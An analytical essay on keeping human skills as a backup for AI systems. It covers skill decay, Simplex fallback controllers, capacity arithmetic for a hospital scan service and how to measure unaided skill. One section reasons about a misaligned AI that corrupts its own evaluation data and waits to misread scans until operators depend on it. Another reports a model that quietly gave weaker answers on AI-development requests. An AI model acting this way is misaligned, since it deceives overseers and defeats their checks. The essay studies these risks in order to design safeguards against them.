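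| Volunteer navigators | A reserve of experts | Closed in 2002 after about 20 years | Nothing |
| Airline pilots | Finding the way by radio beacon | None of 16 tested still practised it | Nothing in that group |
| Mississippi hospital | Charting on paper for long periods | Nearly 15 years | A ransomware attack |
| AccComp, accountants | Manual fixed-asset accounts | Over a decade | A change of software |
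| Dutch elections | Paper ballots in most places | Less than a generation | A televised hack of the machines |
| Swedish shops | Everyday use of cash | From 40 to 5 per cent of shoppers in 15 years | A 2026 law meant to stop the decline |
| US nuclear weapons | Making Fogbank | More than a decade | A warhead that needed it |

These cases do not give a rate of decay. They come from organisations that revived a skill, needed it in a crisis or let a researcher study them, so programmes that succeeded or failed unnoticed are missing. Nobody seems to have followed a group of preservation programmes from the start and counted how many were still running after ten years.

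Most of the people or companies covered by the Navy poll, the NASA simulator study and FERC's study of power companies had not kept up the practice in question. These samples are small or informal, but they suggest that neglect is common when nobody checks.

The practices that lasted usually had an examiner, as the Merchant Marine Academy's star navigation and the nuclear operators' training did. Rules without a test, such as the Navy's requirement to take daily star sights, did not last as well.

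### Why practice lapses

Dropping practice saves money in this year's budget, but the resulting loss may never appear in any account. In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In her baseline, the firm loses no output until it runs short of seniors in 2032. The loss reaches 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. The firm's capacity for work that the AI does not cover falls 41 per cent by 2035 and 79 per cent by 2050. These dates depend heavily on how quickly AI absorbs expert knowledge, which Catrinescu calls the least certain part of her model. The delay matters more than the exact figures, because few of the managers who dropped practice will still be in post to take responsibility for the loss.

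Warning managers about skill loss would therefore achieve little, according to Caosun and Aral, because the managers in their model already know about it. They suggest deferring part of a manager's bonus for several years and tying it to what the staff can still do. That requires measuring unaided skill, which almost nobody does. AI raises output at first whether or not skill is eroding, so a firm that tracks only output cannot detect the erosion. A ship's navigator learns her error when she checks her star fix against GPS, but a lawyer who drafts every contract with AI has no such check unless her firm occasionally tests her without it.

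Programmes also end when their teachers leave. After a large trial in 2000 favoured planned caesareans for babies positioned bottom first, many obstetricians stopped delivering them vaginally. By 2006 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists accepted that vaginal delivery could be reasonable in some cases, but it expected most doctors to prefer caesareans because so few still had the expertise. Many hospitals no longer had anyone to teach the method.

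AI may also reduce the supply of future teachers by reducing the hiring of juniors. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get good results from AI because they spent years developing judgement without it, and that fewer successors are following them. In payroll data cited by Catrinescu, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work. Part of that gap may have other causes. But a profession that hires too few juniors for a decade will have few mid-career people to run its training when the current seniors retire, even if all of them have kept their skills.

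## Can people back up an AI that outperforms them?

Even if a radiology department keeps its teachers, hires juniors every year and tests everyone's unaided skill, its AI might still read scans faster and more accurately than anyone on the staff. Whether the staff can serve as a backup depends on what the department wants the backup to do.

| What the backup does | In the radiology department | What people need |
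|---|---|---|
| Match the system | Read every scan as fast and as accurately as the AI | Parity with the AI, in skill and in numbers |
| Give a reduced service | Read the urgent scans and postpone the rest | Adequate skill and enough readers for the essential load |
| Bring things to a safe stop | Send new patients elsewhere and finish with those already there | A rehearsed procedure and somewhere to send patients |
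| Check the output | Reread some of the AI's scans while it keeps running | The ability to notice errors and a way to settle disagreements |

People must be as good as an AI to match its performance, but less accurate people can still help check its work. Suppose the AI misjudges one scan in 100, a human reader misjudges one in 20, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about six scans in 100, and the AI will be right in about five out of six of those disagreements. A hospital that always sided with the reader would therefore do worse than the AI alone. If it settled disagreements with another test, such as a different type of scan, it would catch 95 per cent of the AI's errors by retesting about six patients in 100.

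### A simple controller behind a complex one

The strongest argument that a weaker backup can protect a stronger system comes from control engineering. The computer scientist Lui Sha (2001) proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" and questioned the common belief that building several different versions of software makes it more robust. In his Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can push the machine into a state that the simple one cannot handle.

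Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with the task of sorting a list. A fast program that nobody has managed to verify sorts the list first. A small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The final list is always right, and Sha points out that this holds even if the unverified sorter is a person.

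Checking that a list is sorted is easy, but nobody may be able to tell whether a single command to an aircraft's controls is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the aircraft would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated new controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha writes that the new controller should keep the 777 within the limits in which the second could fly it. This means the aircraft benefits from the new software's performance only where the older software could take over.

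This makes the approach attractive for AI. *Certified Control* (2021) notes that the main controller may include parts that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues add that verifying the safety mechanism does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat that verification when they change the main controller. In principle, a backup could therefore protect against an AI far more capable than itself, though Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

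A lecture based on Sha's slides, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, shows why the backup should be simple. It models the chance that a component is still working after time t as

R = e^(−kCt/E)

C is the component's complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it and k is a constant. A component that fails on average once in 10 years has a 22 per cent chance of still working after 15 years. Three such components that decide by majority vote have only a 13 per cent chance, because at least two must still work. If the original component has a backup one tenth as complex, the chance that at least one of them still works is 89 per cent. If the two split the original development budget equally, the chance is still 75 per cent. These figures assume that the component and its backup fail independently and that the switch between them always works.

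The lecture uses the example of power steering. If the power fails, a mechanical link still lets the driver steer, though with more effort. People who back up an AI should likewise have a smaller job than the AI. Crenshaw (2008) warns in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, that Simplex is useless where engineers cannot separate a minimum set of functions from the merely desirable ones. That separation is possible in radiology as long as some scans can wait.

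### When people have to take over

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, lists three requirements for switching from the complex controller to the simple one. The switch must happen before the machine breaks any limit, the simple controller must be able to run the machine from that point, and the machine must then stay within its limits and settle where its operators want it. The switch therefore cannot wait until the machine reaches a limit. Foo compares waiting that long to a driver trying to stop just before the car hits a wall.

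Hobbs and colleagues describe a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It has not crashed yet, but no driver or computer can stop it in time. The highest speed from which a car can still stop is v = √(2ad), where a is its maximum deceleration and d is the distance to the wall. A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 40 metres from about 25 metres per second (90 km/h), but needs about 125 metres from 100 miles an hour. The recovery region is the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover, and the decision module has to switch to that controller at the region's edge.

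It also has to allow for delay. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of shrinking the region by a margin based on how fast the situation can change and how long the module waits between checks. A computer's margin can be small because it checks many times a second, but people need a much larger one because they have to notice the problem, agree to act and get into position.

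In the hospital network with 60 readers on duty, the readers can read 100 scans an hour while 83 urgent ones arrive. If no urgent scan may wait more than an hour, they can take over with a backlog of up to 100. Calling everyone to their stations takes 45 minutes, and if the AI is slowing down and could stop at any moment, up to 62 more scans may pile up in that time. The network therefore has to start the reversal when the backlog reaches 38, even though nothing seems seriously wrong then.

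No warning, however early, would let these readers keep up with the urgent scans that arrive during the network's evening peak. Even if they started with no backlog, they would have 100 scans waiting after three hours. The network would have to move staff to the evening shift or arrange for other hospitals to take some patients.

Few organisations know the limits of their own recovery region. Even for machines, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the quality of the switching rule depends on how well engineers know what the simple controller can recover from. Foo mentions that engineers may have to find the region by experiment in chemical plants, which are hard to model precisely. A hospital could do this with drills that start from worse and worse backlogs until the staff can no longer catch up. It would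 have to repeat the drills because the region shrinks when readers leave or lose skill.

Some systems also have no obvious way to stop safely. An aeroplane cannot halt in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues describe backup controllers that fly it in a safe circle while someone decides what to do next. The closest equivalent for a hospital is to divert ambulances and keep treating its current patients. That is also safe only for a while, and only if other hospitals have room.

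Going back to the AI too soon can also cause problems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that switching back and forth can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. It addresses this with a minimum "dwell time", so that the system settles under the simple controller before the complex one resumes. If a hospital returned scans to the AI as soon as it restarted and then had to withdraw the AI again, staff could lose track of which scans a person had read. It would be safer to clear the backlog first and test the AI on scans that people had already read.

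### Work that people cannot take over

People cannot regain control of some machines once the computers fail. The X-29 was an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021) describes the design as highly unstable, so computers had to adjust the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. Christian Gelzer, chief historian at the NASA centre that tested the aircraft, told CNN that it was "unflyable" without them. The engineers concluded that if all three flight computers failed together, the aircraft would break up before the pilot could eject.

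The X-29 was so unstable that no amount of hand-flying practice would have made the pilot a fallback, so it relied on redundant computers. Each of its three digital computers had an analog backup, and if two digital ones failed, the whole system switched to analog. According to NASA, the risk of total failure was no greater than the risk of mechanical failure in a conventional aircraft. The designers accepted the instability because making an aircraft stable adds drag. The flights confirmed that the X-29 was very manoeuvrable, but they did not show the overall drag reduction that earlier studies had predicted.

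Even an excellent pilot is no help if he cannot act in time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student who passed out in a tight turn while flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, saw the dive and ordered him three times by radio to recover. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor was surely the better pilot, but the automatic system was connected to the controls and had to perform only one manoeuvre.

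Other work is slow enough for people, but there is too much of it. Suppose the hospital network comes to rely on its AI for years. Scans become cheap, so doctors order them where they once examined patients by hand, and the essential load rises from 2,000 scans a day to 8,000. The network also cuts the readers on duty from 60 to 20. The fallback capacity ratio, the share of essential work that people could do unaided, is now

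F = (20 × 50 × 0.8) / 8,000 = 0.1

Before these changes, F was 1.2. Practice cannot restore it. Even if all 20 readers read unaided every day and kept all of their old skill, F would rise only to 0.125, and seven out of eight urgent scans would still go unread. At 80 per cent of full skill, the network would need 200 readers on duty. Keeping all 60 readers would have left F at 0.3, and holding the load at 2,000 would have left it at 0.4, so neither measure alone would have been enough.

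In an emergency the network might ask doctors to order fewer scans. If orders went back to 2,000 a day, the readers could cover 800 of them, or 40 per cent. But the doctors would have to decide which patients could do without a scan, and those who had always ordered one might not know how to examine the patient instead. Someone would also have to pick out the 800 most urgent scans, which is another job the AI may have been doing.

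In software, the work may also be too opaque for people to take over. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its own model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure does not give Claude's share of the work, since people still decide what to build. A firm that lost its AI could also write less new code for a few weeks without much harm.

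Code already in use is a bigger problem, because someone has to repair it when it breaks. A firm with two million lines of code might have 40 programmers who together cover all of it, each knowing 50,000 lines well enough to fix them. If an AI expands the software to ten million lines, they cover only a fifth of it. They may be as skilled as ever, but nobody has ever understood the rest. Maintaining their general programming skills would not solve this. They would need to study the firm's own code, for instance by repairing randomly chosen parts of it without the AI.

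Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present a theoretical model of this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of automating work falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking that work depends on people's time and experience. More work therefore becomes cheap to produce but too expensive for people to check, and firms have a private incentive to use it anyway. They point out that the first popular AI products were ones whose output people could judge in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. How far the gap widens depends on whether better tools can make checking cheaper. Checking that a list is sorted takes only one pass through it, however complex the program that sorted it. Automated tests can make other programs easier to check too, but a test finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to test for.

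### Why a misaligned AI is a harder case than an outage

An outage is usually obvious and unrelated to how ready people are to cope. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend, may fail without anyone noticing, and its failures may not be random. Such behavior would weaken the case for Simplex, whether or not today's systems show it.

The decision module needs to know the true state of the machine. Crenshaw writes that Simplex can protect only properties that the system can observe, and only against failures that its developers foresaw. An early version that balanced a pendulum on a moving cart could not have kept the pendulum upright with a corrupt sensor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design guards only against faults in the complex controller. Sha requires that the complex part be unable to corrupt the simple part.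 In a hospital, the AI that reads the scans might also compile the figures on missed cancers that managers use to decide whether to keep it. The managers would need evidence that the AI cannot alter, such as biopsy results from an outside laboratory.

Misaligned behaviour may also come at the worst time. The lecture's reliability formula treats failures as random, so a backup that works 86 per cent of the time is useful 86 per cent of the time. But an AI that could choose when to act against its operators would do the most damage when they were least able to respond, for example after the hospital's capacity had fallen to a tenth of what it needed. It would have less to gain from acting against people who could still do without it. Years of good work would not show that the system was safe, because an AI waiting until its operators were less able to respond would produce the same record.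 Yet managers would reasonably treat that record as a reason to cut staff.

Random checks still help. Suppose the AI deliberately misreads 8 of the 8,000 scans each day, and people recheck 100 chosen at random each day. They have about a 10 per cent chance of drawing at least one misread scan on a given day and about a 95 per cent chance within a month. This works only if the AI cannot tell which scans people will check and the people checking recognise the error when they see it. Even then, one misread scan looks like an honest mistake, so someone has to notice that the errors have something in common, such as the same kind of patient.

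The people who judge the AI may also depend on it to search the records and summarise the evidence, and their department may be unable to function without it. This dependence raises the level of suspicion they need before they act. Suppose continuing with a misaligned system would do 100 units of harm, and switching to manual work would prevent this but do 2 units of harm itself, whether or not the suspicion was right. The hospital should then switch as soon as it thinks the chance of misalignment is above 2 per cent. If its manual fallback is so weak that switching would do 60 units of harm, it should wait until the chance exceeds 60 per cent. Evidence of hidden misalignment is likely to be weak and open to dispute, so an organisation in that position might never switch.

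### Backups that are not people

If people cannot do the work, the backup has to be something else, such as an older AI model. The Boeing 777 is a limited precedent, because its second controller came from the 747, whose control laws were simple as well as old. Last year's AI model may be almost as hard to verify as this year's, and it has a much shorter track record than the 747's control laws had. An older model is still a sensible fallback for an outage or a faulty update, because staff know how it behaves and the hospital once relied on it. It is a weaker fallback for misalignment, because the same company probably trained both models in similar ways and the older one may have the same flaw.

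An older model needs upkeep, much as paper records and cash do. Someone has to keep it connected to the scanners and run it on live cases every week, or the connections will break without anyone noticing. Sha's condition also means the newer AI should not maintain the older one's software. People would still have to limit the work to what the older model can do. If a hospital introduced a new type of scan after switching models, it would have no machine backup for that scan.

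An AI from another company may still share flaws with the AI it backs up. According to Foo's slides, engineers who write separate programs have no method of making sure that the programs fail independently, and the aviation software standard DO-178B discourages reliance on this technique. Catalini and colleagues similarly warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

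Suppose two AIs read all 8,000 scans and each misreads 1 per cent, or 80 a day. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same scan less than once a day. They will disagree on about 158 scans, which four of the 20 readers could settle, as long as those readers can tell which AI is right. But suppose half of each AI's errors are shared. Each day, both AIs will misread the same 40 scans, and the readers won't be alerted because the AIs agree. The AIs will disagree on only 80 scans, so the readers' workload will halve and managers may think the AIs have improved. To measure how many errors the AIs share, the hospital needs a set of scans whose correct reading it knows from another source, such as surgery or later illness.

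The hospital would also need to know that the second company could handle its full volume, which is doubtful if many hospitals drop the same AI on the same day and all turn to the same alternative.

A third option is to limit how far essential services grow around the AI. This applies the 777's rule to an organisation, so the AI could take it only into situations where the fallback could take over. With 20 readers at 80 per cent of full skill, the network would let no more than 800 scans a day become essential. With 60 readers, the limit would be 2,400. The AI could still read 8,000, provided that the patients having the other scans could wait or be examined another way. The network would therefore have to keep those other examinations available, along with doctors who can perform them.

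This is the only one of the three that keeps the work within what people can do, and it may be the hardest to maintain. A scan is less useful if doctors aren't allowed to rely on it, so some patients would miss out on better care. A hospital that ignored the limit could treat more people at lower cost, so a regulator would probably have to enforce it. People would also have to notice when a service became essential, which can happen gradually and without anyone deciding it should. One test would be to ask each department every year which patients would come to harm if the AI were off for a week.

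The network could combine these measures by keeping people ready to read the 800 most urgent scans and an older model ready for the other 7,200. This would fully cover an ordinary outage. But if the network stopped the AI because of a flaw that the older model might share, it could count only on its readers, who could cover a tenth of the work.

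## Could skill preservation be extended to most work that AI does?

Pilots have a short list of manual skills to maintain, and a regulator can ground them if they fail a check. Claims handlers and programmers may use AI for most of their work, and usually nobody tests what they could do without it. Medicine is somewhere in between, and several of the most detailed proposals for preserving skills come from that field.

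### Rules for working without AI

In December 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, a professional body for doctors who perform colonoscopies and similar examinations, published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. It contains six statements, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the experts who voted on it. The first is that clinicians need basic competence in standard endoscopy before they use AI. The last is that hospitals should track measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce it. If results get worse, a hospital may consider removing the software. It may also need a "washout period" without AI to find out what its doctors can do alone.

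Mori and colleagues set no minimum number of unaided examinations, and they found too little evidence to recommend whether trainees should start with AI or learn the basics first. Their statements rest on expert opinion and are not binding. *Training future endoscopists* (2026), a survey of American trainees, proposes a stricter sequence in which trainees would start without AI, try it in simulation and use it more as their skills grow. Before introducing AI, programmes would set clear benchmarks for finding polyps unaided. Nobody has tested this sequence.

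Checking a trainee against such a benchmark takes many cases. Suppose her true rate is 30 per cent and the standard is 25. After 100 unaided examinations, her measured rate could easily be 9 points too high or too low, so the programme could not tell whether she meets the standard. It would need about 320 examinations to narrow the margin to 5 points. Recorded examinations with known growths would give an answer sooner, but they would test only whether she recognises a growth, not how well she handles the camera.

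Another rule makes people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs that forced people to think for themselves reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but people liked those designs least. Neither study measured whether the rule preserves skill over months. It probably does help, because the person does the whole task each time and the AI still serves as a check. But it takes as much time as working unaided, so it suits a radiologist better than a programmer whose AI writes thousands of lines a day. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests for approval stop thinking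 about them, and people could come to make compulsory first judgements with just as little thought.

Periods without AI have hardly any evidence behind them, apart from the two colonoscopy studies, whose results conflicted.

Unaided examinations are easier to arrange. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a professional body based in Britain, decided to end most remote exams from March 2026 because cheating had become too sophisticated for its safeguards. But candidates sit these exams to qualify, not every year as nuclear operators must. The research firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that half of organisations would require "AI-free" skills assessments by the end of 2026, but that doesn't show that employers have adopted them.

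*AI as Teammate* reports that medical schools' policies on AI range from prohibition to enthusiastic adoption. It argues that these policies apply to whole year groups, when the decision that matters is made task by task. It proposes four classes of task. In the first, AI does work that the learner knows nothing about yet. In the second, a learner who already has the skill works with AI to do more than either could alone. In the third, AI supports a learner who still does the reasoning. The fourth, called Non-Negotiable, covers tasks that only human experts should teach, either because AI cannot supply the judgement or because handing over the task would harm the learner too much.

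However, learners would do much of this sorting themselves, and novices are bad at it. The paper cites a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95 to 98 per cent overestimated how well they had taken a history or examined a patient. The first class is also risky because if AI does whatever a learner doesn't know, she may never learn it. A supervisor would therefore have to decide when each task moves to another class.

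Governments have so far concentrated on oversight. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who must be able to override the system or decide not to use it. The Act does not require that anyone be able to do the system's work. A hospital could comply with staff who know when to switch off an AI that reads scans but cannot read the scans themselves.

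### Letting software route work to people

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that software dividing work between AI agents and people should occasionally give a person a task it would otherwise give to a machine, purely to maintain their skills. Experts might also have to justify their judgements in writing or list the ways a decision could go wrong. For a junior worker, the system would track what she can do and pick tasks slightly beyond it. The AI might supply a template at first, then withdraw its help as she improved. They think this would teach her more than watching an AI work.

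The Navy's rule on daily star sights failed because busy navigators skipped them. Software that assigns the work could solve this problem because it can make practice the default. It can also record the engagement share and vary the cases, and it could send the finished work to the AI for checking so that fewer mistakes reach customers.

The proposal is tentative, and they report no test of it. They expect it to cause only minor inefficiencies, but the models of practice and forgetting discussed earlier imply that people need practice on anywhere from a quarter to more than nine in ten cases. A manager under pressure could also turn the feature off.

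If the routing system is itself the AI that people may one day need to replace, it would determine which skills they keep, and a fault in it could leave them out of practice on the tasks they would have to take over. People could set the schedule instead, or a simple program could pick cases at random.

### How most jobs differ from flying and seafaring

The most obvious difference between flying and most work that AI does is the number of tasks. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists about 19,000 tasks. If an accountant used AI for 20 of her tasks and needed two hours of practice a month on each, she would spend 40 hours a month practising, about a quarter of her working time. A pilot can practise manual flying in a few simulator sessions and during part of an ordinary flight.

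Most jobs also have no licensing body. Only about one American worker in five holds a licence. For everyone else, the employer decides whether to test unaided skill, whereas the practices that lasted in other fields usually had an outside examiner.

The work also keeps changing. The geometry of a star sight has not changed since navigators first used sextants, so an old textbook is still correct, but an office procedure may last only a year. Someone who practises last year's way of handling an insurance claim could be preparing for forms that the insurer no longer uses. If the firm has redesigned the procedure around AI, there may be no unaided version to practise, and somebody would have to invent one.

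Competition makes it harder to extend skill preservation to most work. All US airlines have to meet the same simulator rules, so none gains an advantage by skipping them, but a design studio that drops unaided practice can undercut one that keeps it. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same to happen with safety checks in markets where AI agents compete on price and speed. They propose a mandatory minimum of checks for certain kinds of work, such as financial transactions and health data. Regulators could set a minimum for practice too, but it would be harder to inspect, because an automatic check leaves a record of whether it ran, while a log of unaided hours is weak evidence of what anybody learned.

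### Where future experts would come from

Airlines have to hire junior pilots because the rules require two people in the cockpit. A first officer learns the job beside a captain, even when the autopilot does most of the flying. Few other employers have to keep a junior position like this. If AI does the simple tasks that beginners used to do, a firm has little immediate reason to hire beginners.

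*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how a firm can lose human skill without anyone intending it. AI produces work that looks like a skilled person's, and managers conclude that it has replaced the skill. They then hire fewer people and rely more on outside AI suppliers. The firm maintains its output, but the remaining experts have more to check and fewer people to teach, and eventually too few people understand the firm's systems. Rohde calls the first stage masking and the later one erosion. The paper draws on other studies and has no new data. It cites a statement by the software company Salesforce that AI had reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service, but accepts that such statements don't prove one-for-one replacement.

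When a profession hires fewer beginners, the number of experts doesn't fall until years later, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, who each work for 40 years and count as experts after ten. It hires 25 beginners a year and has 750 experts. If it hires half as many for ten years and then returns to normal, it still has 750 experts at the end of the ten years. The number then falls by a sixth, to 625, over the next decade and doesn't start to recover for another 20 years. If it stopped hiring altogether, it would also have 750 experts after ten years, but none after 40.

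Every method of preserving competence described so far depends on this supply. Governments could pay for training posts that employers no longer need, much as Medicare pays part of the cost of training new doctors in American hospitals. But hiring beginners will not help much if they use AI for everything. In a 2026 survey cited in *AI as Teammate*, 85.5 per cent of medical trainees said they used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1 per cent had received no formal instruction in AI.

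### What users did when they lost an AI model

Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lost access to it on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order arrived at 5:21 pm that day, barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no way to verify its users' nationality. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* puts the outage at 19 days, though it was probably slightly shorter.

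When Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5, the fallback was another model. *Grounded*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that by 9:59 that evening, software that called Fable 5 received an error message pointing to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not affect. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggested that companies find every internal tool that used either suspended model and disable or reroute it. None of these accounts describes anyone going back to unaided work, although nobody seems to have surveyed users.

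People had little reason to go back to working without AI. Fable 5 was three days old, so nobody had lost a skill by relying on it, and other models could do much of the same work. The episode therefore shows how easily firms can change models, but it gives almost no evidence about whether their staff could work without one. It also shows that a model can disappear within hours for reasons unrelated to its customers. An order against all of one company's models would push users to its competitors. Changing suppliers would not help if a problem affected every major model, which is why Tomašev and colleagues list dependence on a few underlying models as a threat to the whole system.

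The model also came back with a new filter which, according to MacRumors, blocked the technique behind the government's concern in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic warned that the filter might also stop some legitimate coding requests. BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, said that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and attributed the drop to requests that the filter passed to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently verified those results.

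At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to requests it classified as work on developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Developers discovered this within hours, and Anthropic apologised and promised to make such restrictions visible. Those developers were experts who could recognise a poor answer, but someone who had stopped doing the work herself might not have noticed.

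Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there in the spring of 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the daily output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools that bypass such blocks also rose in Italy over the same period, so some of the recovery may have come from regained access to ChatGPT, and some from programmers going back to the way they had worked a few months earlier. Programmers who had relied on AI for years might take longer to recover.

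### Three ways to preserve skill more widely

Organisations could extend preservation beyond aviation and medicine by having everyone practise, by keeping a small core of experts, or by recording how to do the work. To compare these roughly, suppose a firm has 1,000 staff who each produce, as assumed earlier, three units of work a day with AI, or one without it at full skill. Of the firm's 3,000 daily units, 300 are essential. Staff who never practise can do none of this work without AI, but each member of the core can retrain five colleagues at a time to two thirds of full skill in three months.

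| | Practice for everyone | Core of 50 experts | Records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff do | All spend 10 per cent of their time unaided | 50 people always work unaided | Some write down procedures and collect solved cases |
| Normal output given up | 6.7 per cent | 3.3 per cent | The time spent writing |
| Essential work covered on the first day | All of it, if people keep 30 per cent of their skill | 17 per cent | None |
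| Essential work covered after six months | All of it | All of it, with 28 per cent to spare | Depends on who can learn from the records |

Practice for everyone does well in this example because the number of people makes up for the skill each has lost. It also helps on ordinary days, since people who still do the work are more likely to notice when the AI gets it wrong, and the firm doesn't have to predict which task it will need to take back. But 10 per cent of someone's time, spread over 20 tasks, may not be enough to maintain skill in any of them. A person with 30 per cent of her skill left may also produce wrong work instead of slow work, in which case the firm's real capacity is far smaller. Few firms would accept the cost without a rule that also bound their competitors.

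A core is cheaper and easier to examine. The firm can train 50 people to a high standard and test them every year. If each member stays for 25 years, the firm has to recruit only two a year, so it could keep a supply of experts even after the wider profession has stopped hiring. But the core could cover only a sixth of the essential work on the first day, and its members would have to stop doing even that to teach full time. That is acceptable for keeping accounts but not for reading urgent scans, where a core would have to be large enough to do all the essential work from the start. Members would also spend their careers working more slowly than their colleagues, and might leave unless the firm paid them well. They would need to keep up with changes in the firm's work, or they would preserve a method that no longer fits it.

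Records are the only option that could plausibly cover thousands of tasks. They cost little, and the AccComp accountants' manuals helped train new staff. The hardest part to record is what Rohde calls tacit knowledge, the practical understanding people gain by taking part in the work. Manuals are useful only to readers who understand the basics, and someone has to revise them whenever the procedure changes. AI could write the manuals cheaply, but a firm that stopped trusting the AI could not trust its manuals either. The most useful records to keep are probably cases solved before the firm adopted AI, along with their outcomes, on paper or on a computer that would still work if the main network failed.

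I expect most organisations to need a mixture of approaches. Services where harm begins within hours need a core of practised staff large enough to handle the essential load, and a regulator to require it. Work that can wait for months can rely on records and a few people able to teach from them. Practice for everyone is the hardest to justify as insurance, but it makes sense early in a career, when it also trains people whom a core could later recruit. Unaided practice therefore cannot extend to most of the work that AI does, but written plans for returning work to people could cover much of it.

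### How to measure unaided skill

Asking people how well they could work without AI is not a reliable test. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows how badly people can misjudge their own performance.

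A firm could instead draw finished jobs from its archive, remove the answers and have staff redo them on computers with no access to AI. Markers would score this work for accuracy and time alongside work done with AI and work from before the firm adopted it, without knowing which was which. Drawing the jobs at random stops people from rehearsing. The firm needn't test everyone. If 60 randomly chosen staff take the test and 42 pass, the share of all staff who could pass is probably between 58 and 82 per cent. That is precise enough to show whether the firm has a serious skill gap, but not to detect a small decline from one year to the next.

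A firm has to mark answers against real outcomes, such as a biopsy or a tax assessment, because marking them against the AI's answers would give full marks to people who had picked up the AI's mistakes. *AI as Teammate* uses the term mis-skilling for learning a flawed method that passes for competence, a third kind of skill failure besides deskilling and never-skilling. It cites an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students would with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy.
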